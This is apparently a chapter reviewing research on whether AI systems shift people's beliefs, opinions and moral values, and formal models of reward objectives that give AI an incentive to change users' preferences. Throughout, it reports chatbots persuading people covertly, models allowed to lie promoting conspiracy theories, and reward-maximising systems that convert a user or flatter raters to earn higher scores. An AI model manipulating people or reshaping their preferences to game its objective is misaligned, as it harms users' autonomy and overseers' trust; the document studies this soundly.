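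Whether an engineer should follow these changes or ignore them depends on why they happened. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Someone who weighed all eight facts on Monday might look only at dependent children by Friday. If that person was tired, the engineer should keep Monday's answers, but if practice helped them work out what matters, Friday's answers are better. Keswani and colleagues concede that researchers can't distinguish these cases by looking at choices, even over several sessions, and that somebody has to ask people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the man who orders beef raises the same problem, except that in this study the person's behaviour changes and its explanation is still ambiguous.

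A third possibility is that people form their preferences when asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research in which people seemed to do this, influenced by the wording and the other options on offer. Few people have a view on how to allocate kidneys before they join a study. After 300 comparisons they may have one that the questions helped create, in which case their target was indeterminate at first and became more definite because researchers measured it.

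The study has limits. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. People who come back that often are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the figures may understate how unstable the general public's judgements are. Those who finished took a little over eight days on average, and nobody took much more than two weeks, so the data could miss large changes in a person's views on kidney allocation over a year. The participants were also lay people deciding imaginary cases, and transplant surgeons might be more consistent.

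### Beliefs

If a person's answers drift on their own, the target for alignment is not constant, and if an AI system changes them, the target also depends on the system. Researchers who study this kind of influence measure beliefs, opinions and values, and sometimes use one name for all three. A belief is about what is true, an opinion is a judgement on a particular question, and a value is something a person cares about across many questions. For example, a mother who learns that a vaccine is safe might change her opinion about school vaccination while valuing her child's health as much as before.

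The longest-running evidence concerns beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered with evidence against that theory. A control group talked to the model about something else. Among 2,044 believers in the main analyses, the conversations lowered belief by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. People also became less likely to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. The effect was still there two months later, though only the smaller of the two experiments, with 748 people, included a follow-up.

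*Science*, which published the study, later issued a warning about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging files added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. They released the corrected data in September 2026, and the figures above reflect it. Independent replication is more reassuring than the team's own reanalysis, and Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

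The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that had permission to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

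Stigler and Becker could accept all of this, since it doesn't require anyone's tastes to have changed. A pair of experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) fits their view quite well. The participants were 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 American election. A model that tailored its arguments to each person's values lowered participants' confidence that there had been fraud, but no more than a model that tailored only the information.

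Beliefs about people are harder to separate from attitudes towards them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, used the same kind of conversation against myths about Jews. According to the Anti-Defamation League, the American organisation against antisemitism that supported the study, participants also came to view Jews more favourably. Removing a false reason for disliking Jews was apparently enough to change this attitude, without any argument that participants should care about them.

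For an engineer working with a reward model, a change in a rater's beliefs can matter as much as a change in their values. A rater who stops believing that NASA faked the moon landings will mark answers about NASA differently, even if they cared about the truth all along.

### Opinions

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side. As Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that took that side. They also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards, when the assistant was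 no longer suggesting text, which suggests that they had not merely accepted its sentences to save effort.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that the finding held up in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics were more serious this time and included the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In both studies, people answered the survey after writing, so some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written. A survey a month later would better test whether they had changed their minds.

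In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

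When GPT-4 had personal facts about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. In comparisons of one debate of each kind, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.812/2.812). The average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the estimated difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

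The experiment doesn't establish that personalisation makes AI persuasive, though many writers have taken it as proof. Personalised GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 without personalisation, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error in the original comparison. The debates were also unusual because participants had to defend a side assigned by the researchers. In most conditions, though not with personalised GPT-4, they finished more attached to that side than they had been at the start. The advantage of personalised GPT-4 may therefore lie partly in preventing this increase in attachment. Salvi and colleagues did not measure agreement again after the debate, so the study can't show how long any of these effects lasted.

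### Moral judgements and values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral judgements, which are closer to what people care about. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For another four acts, the participant had a neutral conversation. Forty-seven people came back about two weeks later. The table gives their average ratings, though only 26 people contributed to the first row.

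| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stayed neutral | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People did not find the persuasive chatbot any more convincing than the neutral one, so they had probably not noticed its influence. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to support that. The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle, and an unusually high or low rating tends to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation for the change. Even so, the change was in participants' verdicts on particular acts. Their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much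 less consistently, which would be odd if the chatbot had altered a general value.

A larger experiment tested whether talking to an AI changes people's moral principles. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one version or the other. They then estimated each person's leanings towards rules and towards consequences separately, so that one could rise without the other falling. People leaned more towards the kind of reasoning their version used. Their leaning towards the other kind hardly changed. Two weeks later, the gap between the groups was still 0.53 standard deviations for rules and 0.73 for consequences, down from 0.90 and 0.98 straight after the conversations.

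Those are large effects for an afternoon's conversation. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas on all three occasions and discussed each one at length on the second. Some may have remembered what they concluded about a runaway trolley, for example, without becoming more committed to rules in general. Lyu and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, in which the new leanings affected how people judged public policies. This suggests that the change went beyond the dilemmas.

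Only Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values in Schwartz's sense. They had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. Three groups first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think but never to recommend anything. A fourth group read a fixed text by an AI system instead. Everyone then filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

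After the conversations, people put more weight on personal values relative to social ones. On a six-point scale, this shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that only read, and it came mainly from values such as power and achievement. It went in the same direction with all three models, even though none was told to promote any value. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people handled without AI in the same half-hour session. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time people spent on the problem may explain some of the shift.

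The experiments differ in too many ways to show that AI can change moral judgements for weeks but values only for minutes. Teng's and Lyu's chatbots were meant to change people's minds, whereas Rahman's were meant not to. Teng and Lyu also repeated the same cases, while Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions each time, so memory was less likely to prolong an effect. Values can change for longer when somebody sets out to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect on people's values four weeks later.

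### A tool in daily use as a social condition

Widely used AI systems could plausibly be among the social conditions that, on Marx's view, form what people want. Teng and colleagues cite estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from ByteDance. They add that people increasingly ask such systems about health, money and feelings, which they used to discuss with someone they trusted.

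Unlike the unsteadiness that Keswani and colleagues measured, this kind of influence need not cancel out. When people waver independently, those who move one way roughly balance those who move the other. But Rahman and colleagues found that each model gave very similar replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma, even though the users' messages differed a good deal. Suppose that a tenth of a country's adults ask one assistant about some moral question, and that it moves 5% of them in the same direction. National opinion would then shift by half a percentage point, which is close to the average yearly change in American polls on married women's work after 1969. The tenth and the 5% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures.

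A chatbot can affect its user's opinions without changing anybody's job, so it influences people more directly than the steam engine does in Marx's account of how new needs arise. In this respect it is more like a school or a newspaper. The experiments therefore support the broad claim that social conditions form people, but not the narrower claim that relations of production matter most.

Ownership may still matter, because the direction of the influence depends on who gives the instructions. In Lyu's study, the same GPT-4o made one group more attached to rules and the other more attached to consequences. The researchers chose the direction in the experiment, and the companies that own the models largely choose it in daily life. Whether a system could also acquire such an aim through training, without anyone intending it, is a separate question. Marx would probably have seen this influence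 as a new case of the educator who also needs educating. He would also have objected to treating users as passive, since they can argue with a chatbot, ignore it or switch to another.

The persuasion experiments probably miss some of the ways a tool can shape its users. *Constructive Alignment* draws on a long line of work in philosophy and psychology which holds that tools change what people come to want by directing their attention and making some actions easier than others. An AI system can also influence people by giving an answer without any argument for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased system's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Over repeated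 trials, their own judgements became more biased too.

These results fall well short of supporting a claim about whole societies. Tomašev and colleagues reasonably cite several of them as grounds for including AI in a model of changing norms, but the experiments can't establish how large AI's effect would be over decades. None of them followed people for longer than two months, whereas East and West Germans still differed nearly thirty years after reunification. The participants were mostly Americans recruited online, along with some young adults in Hong Kong.

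The experiments also change only one person's conversation, leaving that person's family, employer and newspapers as they were. Outside the laboratory, a man's assistant may change his opinion while his wife's assistant convinces her of the opposite, or all his neighbours may come to agree with him. The people around him could weaken the effect in the first case and strengthen it in the second. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to give an assistant to some whole towns and withhold it from others for several years. This gets harder as more people use these systems, because fewer towns without them remain for comparison.

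## Mathematical models of an AI that can change a person's preferences

In most of the persuasion experiments, a chatbot changed people's minds because researchers had told it to. A system might also do this without being told to, if changing its users were the easiest way to score well on its objective. Such an objective creates an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues compared possible objectives in a mathematical model and found that they either reward influence the person may not want or allow the system to do very little.

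### One reward function for each state of mind

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states of the world, actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a dynamic-reward MDP. Its rule for change is

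$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action $a_t$. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, $\theta$ never moved.

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. People can use their current reward function to judge moments when they will be in a different state of mind, as a sober man can object to what he will want when drunk.

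Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, has two possible states of mind. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy material, which converts him or keeps him converted, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. Carroll and colleagues chose these scores for illustration:

| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
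| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, original Bob would give 30 points to an AI that always did nothing and −300 to one that always showed him the material. Converted Bob would give −300 to the first and +300 to the second. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy (rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

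The model assumes that the designers already know both of Bob's reward functions and exactly how each action affects him. Real designers would have to learn this from people like the participants in *Moral Change or Noise?*, whose changes of mind were hard to tell from slips. But the assumption makes the argument stronger, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about Bob.

### How an AI that aims to please converts Bob

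A designer might reasonably want the AI to make Bob as satisfied as possible at every moment, by his own standards at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the score that $R_{\theta_t}$, Bob's reward function at step $t$, gives to what happens at that step. If the AI always does nothing, it earns $10H$. If it always shows conspiracy material, it earns −100 at the first step, because Bob has not changed yet, and +100 at every later step. That comes to $100H - 200$.

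| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to convert him. This is true even if the AI has no views about conspiracies and no wish to deceive anyone. According to Carroll and colleagues, many recommender systems that use reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count a user's clicks as they happen.

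The AI's choice depends on the scores, and both versions of Bob have a reason to inflate theirs. If original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the first push −10,000, and the AI would then leave him alone unless it planned very far ahead. But converted Bob could inflate his scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, although the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Dividing all of converted Bob's scores by 20 would leave his rankings unchanged, but conversion would then earn 5 points a step, doing nothing would still earn 10, and the AI would never convert him.

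Adding up scores across different states of mind can even favour an action that the person opposes in all of them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person prefers to be left alone by the AI both before and after it changes them. Before the change, they give being left alone 5 points and being changed 0. Afterwards they score both options 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Over a long run, the AI therefore gets a higher total by changing the person, for 20 points a step, than by leaving them alone, for 5.

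### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI influenced Bob by comparing him with how he would have turned out if the AI had always done nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would have with an inactive AI. The definition includes side effects, so the AI need not be trying to change anybody.

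They then prove a theorem about systems that maximise real-time reward. It assumes that a person has two possible states of mind, that each action has a predictable effect, and that a person who has changed can't change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, and it plans far enough ahead, then every best policy changes the person.

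The reason is that the system loses points only once, when it changes someone, and gains points at every later step. Even a tiny gain per step is enough. If converted Bob gave conspiracy material only +11, the first step would lose the AI 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later step would gain it one. The AI would be ahead from the 112th step, which is within four months if it makes one recommendation a day. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, since he changes back when the AI stops showing him the material, but an AI that gains from showing it has no reason to stop.

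A system that looks only one step ahead can still do harm because it ignores delayed effects. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to learn how to make its users addicted. In one of their constructed examples, influencing the person isn't worthwhile for the system over five steps or fewer, becomes worthwhile over six to fifteen, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen because the changed person's enthusiasm wears off.

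It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time. But its engineers may score each choice by how long the user keeps watching afterwards, then retrain the recommender on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the recommender's predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining makes it behave as if it had planned the whole session.

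### Serving the preferences a person started with

An obvious way to stop the AI from benefiting from Bob's later preferences is to score every step by the preferences he had at the start. This is the initial reward. Inverse reinforcement learning comes close to it when a system learns from a person's behaviour and then acts for a long time on what it learned.

It works for Bob if the engineers learn his reward function before his conversion. If they learn it afterwards, the AI will keep him converted, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. This is lock-in for one person. Retraining the AI every year might not help, because each year the engineers would ask a converted Bob what he wanted.

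A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that ignoring later preferences can give an AI a reason to change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences each step scores −10, for a total of −1,000 after a hundred steps. The policy still counts as best because the assistant evaluates every step by his original ambition. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases where the later unhappiness is arbitrarily large.

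Some people would say that Derek got what he wanted, since he never expected poetry to make him happy. That is a serious view of what matters in a life. It gives Derek a reason to keep writing if he still accepts it, but it is a much weaker reason for an assistant to hold him to that view when he no longer does.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. In the table, Bob starts out unconverted, Derek starts out ambitious, and the AI plans at least three steps ahead unless the objective forbids it. The table shows the least desirable policy when several tie for best, as Carroll and colleagues do.

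| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Lock-in, or lasting unhappiness |
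| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
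| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

An AI that maximizes final reward converts Bob even sooner than one that maximizes real-time reward. One push is enough, because a converted Bob looks back and gives it +100, while an unconverted Bob would have given only +10 for being left alone. The usual way of training language models resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after they have read it. Winning the rater over with flattery or an air of authority can therefore raise an answer's score. Carroll and colleagues stress that the resemblance is rough. If each answer counts as one step, the same training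 looks more like myopic reward, and it rewards influencing the rater, who may never use the system.

Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the AI may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under the reward function of every possible state of mind the person could have. Among those policies, the AI picks one that no other permitted policy can improve on for one state of mind without scoring lower for another. ParetoUD doesn't compare scores between states of mind, so rescaling converted Bob's scores would make no difference.

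The rule does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but both future selves agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's and Derek's cases, the present and possible future selves agree on nothing, so the AI has to do nothing. Unless it happens to privilege the right preferences, an objective in the table spares both men only by keeping the AI idle.

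The cases of Bob and Derek are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems face such choices. But they show that each objective can fail, so none of the objectives is safe in general.

### Why one bigger reward function does not settle the matter

An engineer might hope to restore a single, fixed reward function, $R(s, \theta, a)$, by treating Bob's state of mind $\theta$ as one more fact about the world. This works the same way as adding the date to a reward function so that no change of heart counts as a change in values.

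To write the reward function, the engineer must assign one number to showing conspiracy material to converted Bob. Converted Bob rates it +100, and original Bob rates it −100. If the engineer writes +100 because that is how Bob will feel at the time, this is real-time reward again, and the AI converts him. If the engineer writes −100, the engineer is privileging original Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective of this general kind can be expressed as an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, by including the whole history in the state. Designers must still choose the objective first, which means deciding whose preferences count.

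The scores alone aren't enough to make that decision. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores can do both.

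A natural objection is that Bob comes to believe false things, and the model leaves out this difference between the cases. Carroll and colleagues agree that designers could score actions by what a person would think with correct beliefs, though they consider this a moral choice too. Doing so would probably resolve Bob's case, but it helps less with Derek, who was right all along about how poetry would feel, or with Alice, who may already know what fast food does to her.

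### Replies and extensions from 2026

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran build on this model but think ParetoUD is too timid. Doing nothing always passes its test, so they expect it to recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They hold that any system people use a lot will influence them, and that designers should limit and direct this influence instead of trying to avoid it. In their proposal, the AI maximises an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole history, subject to several limits. One concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values:

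$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict at each step, $\gamma$ can give distant conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Another constraint, called reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole history when looking back from its end.

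These two limits would not protect Bob, because once he is thoroughly converted, he has no inner conflict over conspiracy material. He also approves of his conversion in retrospect, which is the weakness of final reward. Protection would have to come from the further limits Kanwal and Tran want on manipulation and on distorting beliefs. Their proposal is only a sketch, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much of it to tolerate.

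*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds a condition that Bob's approval might not meet. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that goes with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. An AI could faithfully pursue the goal somebody gave it while making it increasingly hard for that person to reconsider the goal. None of the eight objectives directly measures whether the person could still change course, because each scores only what happens.

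Other work changes what the model evaluates. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a 2024 framework by Klassen and colleagues in which a system has to satisfy the parties over a whole course of events rather than one output at a time. This would help detect cases like Derek's, where each encouraging message looks harmless. But final reward is also based on a whole course of events, so one still has to specify who judges it. Tomašev and colleagues consider a whole population rather than one user, where people's values also depend on their neighbours.

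### Pettigrew's average of past, present and future selves

Philosophers had met the same problem in people's decisions about their own lives. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from his long uncertainty about whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, so he had to decide whether to choose by his values at the time or by those he would have later.

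One of his examples could almost have come from Marx. Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and conservation would suit her as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she knows people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. She would probably come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

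Pettigrew proposes that she treat her past, present and possible future selves as members of a group and average their utilities:

$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

$U_i(a)$ is how good option $a$ is by the values of self $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. For matters of fact, she uses her present beliefs. Every self wants her beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she relies on her best current evidence, but a later self could complain if she counted only her present values.

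To see how much depends on the weights, suppose that conservation scores 6 by her present values and that her values will stay the same if she chooses it. Police work scores 2 by her present values and 7 by the values it would give her. If her present self has weight $w$, conservation gets 6 and police work gets

$$2w + 7(1 - w) = 7 - 5w.$$

She should join the police only if $w$ is below 0.2. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set such weights.

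He wrote about people making their own decisions, but an AI could use the same rule. Over three steps, original Bob gives conversion −300 and converted Bob gives it +300, while leaving him alone scores 30. If the two Bobs have equal weight, conversion averages 0, so the AI leaves him alone. If each of the three moments has equal weight, converted Bob gets two thirds of the weight and conversion averages 100, so the AI converts him. Both weightings sound fair, but the second also lets the AI increase converted Bob's share by keeping him converted for longer.

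Another difficulty with averaging is that its verdict can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Pettigrew shows this with the example of whether he should adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcomes are "adopt" and "don't adopt", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, so he should adopt. If he divides the first outcome according to whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, the same rule can give adopting a score of 0, so he shouldn't. This happens because his values will shift as he learns what she is like, while the rule combines his later selves' values with his present self's beliefs. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about.

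Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew made real progress, but they worry that a person who resets the weights at every decision will make plans and then abandon them. They also point out that he pays less attention than they do to where the later preferences came from. He took up part of that question in a paper on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under a common test, a nudge is acceptable if people think afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew looks for a different test, because a nudge that changes people's values can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. According to Carroll and colleagues, he suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions.

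### When the selves are different generations

Marx's case differs from Bob's and Aneri's because most of the people whose values differ never meet. Carroll and colleagues think their model would be easy to adapt to a society, with $\theta$ standing for the combined preferences of its members. Pettigrew took his average from methods for groups. Neither discusses Marx, so what follows is an inference from their models.

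The same formulas apply to a population at different times. $U_1$ can represent the preferences of Americans in 1936 and $U_2$ those of Americans in 2025, with a chosen weight for each. A company that fits a reward model to pooled old and new comparisons already does something similar, but its weights depend on how many comparisons it happened to collect each year.

The reasons for averaging are weaker across generations than within one life. If Aneri puts up with a frustrating year of police training, she is the one who later enjoys the job, but a woman who gave up paid work in 1936 was not compensated by her granddaughter's career. Aneri also sets the weights only for her own life, whereas the living set them for everyone, including the dead and the unborn, who can't object. Marx would add that in a society divided into classes, those who own the mills, or the AI systems, would have most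 of the say in setting them.

Pettigrew's answer to the problem about Sophie is also much harder for a society to apply than for one person. Aneri can make a fair guess at what she will care about in ten years. But if Marx was right that satisfying old needs creates new ones, people today can't list everything that people in 2126 will care about, because some of their needs don't exist yet.

The greatest difficulty is with the policy of doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues use to define influence and ParetoUD uses as the standard that any other policy has to meet. They admit that this policy is hard to define even for a single user, since social media researchers can't agree whether the neutral comparison is a chronological feed, random posts or no platform at all. It is harder still to define for a society, because no generation grows up without institutions that form its values.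 An AI that did nothing in 1936 would have left Americans to the employers, schools and newspapers of 1936. Calling the result their "natural" development repeats the mistake Marx found in the economists, who took their own institutions for natural ones. A veto for every generation would have a similar bias toward existing arrangements, since they could continue without anyone's consent. Any policy that made it easier for wives to take jobs would have needed the consent of people who disapproved of it.

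Marx would probably also have noticed that Bob never does anything. In the dynamic-reward model, only the AI acts, and the person is part of the environment it acts on. This simplification was reasonable, because Carroll and colleagues wanted to know what the AI would do. But it repeats the division between those who shape and those who are shaped, which Marx criticised in his third thesis on Feuerbach. A model of the English textile industry built the same way would include everything the employers did to the workers but omit the associations the workers formed.

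## A mathematical model of values that follow social conditions

Carroll and colleagues modelled a single person, whereas Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a population whose values keep changing because society changes. Tomašev's group doesn't mention Marx, but its equations come close to his claim that social conditions form what people value.

### Four influences on a person's values

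Each person in the model has a list of numbers, $V$, that describes their values. A second list, $E$, describes the values that would serve people best under present conditions. Suppose one of the numbers measures how strongly someone feels that a wife belongs at home. A high number might make life easier when few employers hire women, but the best number falls as offices start to hire them. $E$ depends on technology, ecology and institutions, so it reflects more than Marx's relations of production.

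Everyone also has a personal assistant, which keeps an estimate, $M$, of its user's values. At each step the assistant moves this estimate a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's present values:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t).$$

If $\lambda$ is small, the estimate is mostly a record of what the user valued some time ago. The user's own values change by

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + s(\bar V_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + \text{noise}.$$

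The term with $w$ is the person's own adaptation. People whose values don't suit their conditions find life harder and adjust. The term with $s$ pulls a person's values towards $\bar V$, the average of their neighbours' values, and the term with $\alpha$ pulls them back towards the assistant's record of the person's past. The noise represents people trying things out.

Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", which is a confusing name, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it could be called a type of AI influence. An assistant could understand its user perfectly and carry out every request faithfully, yet have an $\alpha$ of zero, just as a good waiter can bring exactly what a customer orders without affecting what the customer likes. Their finding that stronger alignment leaves people worse off is therefore about influence.

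The persuasion experiments don't provide a value for $\alpha$, because they measured how far people moved towards a position that researchers chose, while the assistants in this model move people towards their own past.

### How far values fall behind

Suppose conditions change steadily in one direction, so that $E$ moves by $v$ at every step. Eventually, people's values and the assistants' records also move by $v$ at each step, each a constant distance behind.

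1. The record has to move by $v$ per step, and it moves by $\lambda$ times its distance from the user's values. That distance must therefore be $v/\lambda$.
2. The user's values also have to move by $v$. If they are a distance $L$ behind $E$, adaptation moves them forward by $wL$ and the assistant moves them back by $\alpha v/\lambda$. So $wL - \alpha v/\lambda = v$, which gives

$$L = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

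Neighbours drop out of the calculation because on average everyone is equally far behind. With the default settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. The other rows in this table apply the same formula to different settings.

| Influence $\alpha$ | Learning rate $\lambda$ | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
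| 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.044 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 220 |

The assistant multiplies the lag by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$, so the harm depends on how much influence it has relative to how quickly it updates. Even an assistant with little influence can do a lot of harm if it hardly updates at all. Tomašev and colleagues note that fast updating would partly prevent the problem, but they expect it could make the system swing back and forth in practice.

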